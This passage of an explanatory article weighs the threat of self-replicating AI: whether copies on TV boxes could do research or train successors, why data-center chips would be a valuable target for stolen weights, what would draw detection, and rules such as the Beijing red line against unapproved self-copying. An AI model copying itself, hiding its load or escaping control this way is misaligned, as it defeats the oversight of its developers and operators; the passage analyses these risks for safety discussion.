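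Chan and colleagues used a figure of 500,000 tokens for a day of AI research. At that rate, each copy would need 15 days to do one day's work, and all the copies together would do about 9,000 days' work every day. That is close to the amount OpenAI's research agents might have done in August 2026, but the comparison assumes that the copies are equally good at research. The 500,000-token figure is for AI systems with expert ability, and the copied model struggles even to install another model without mistakes.

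The network would be no better at training a successor. Even if two million boxes could match 40 H100s in training, and communication between them caused no slowdown, they would need almost a year to do the computation used to train Covenant-72B, which was about as good as a model from 2023. The heavy traffic of joint training would also make the network easier to detect.

Copies could still improve in smaller ways. The notes in Anthropic's test raised the success rate at one task without changing any weights, and copies that shared such notes could become better at spreading to common devices. Copies could also replace their weights with those of a better open-weight model as soon as one came out, though that improvement would come from the model's developer and not from the network's own research.

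Data-center chips would be far more useful. Zhou and Freeman call them a clear, high-value target and cite earlier work in which AI agents copied model weights across a cluster of them. A stolen copy of a leading model, running on a few hundred chips, could do more research than any number of TV boxes. But the owner pays for those chips by the hour and other users are waiting for them, so a large unexplained load would probably attract attention. For now, the machines where an AI system could hide most easily would help it least to improve.

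### Rules against unapproved copying

Scientists have tried to set a norm for self-copying AI before the technology is ready. In March 2024, leading AI researchers from China and Western countries met in Beijing and signed a consensus statement on red lines for AI. One of these is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, but it doesn't limit how many copies a company can approve.

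AI companies also treated self-replication as a warning sign. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, listed it among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards. The blog Live in the Future says that Anthropic and OpenAI have since dropped it as a trigger for such safeguards, while scores on self-replication tests have risen.

A rule for developers can't fully prevent self-replication by open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and tell it to spread, and its developer can't withdraw it. Developers can test for the ability before they release the weights, but the Beijing rule would require them to hold back a model that could complete the chain. GLM-5.2 was already public when it completed the chain on Anthropic's simplified network.
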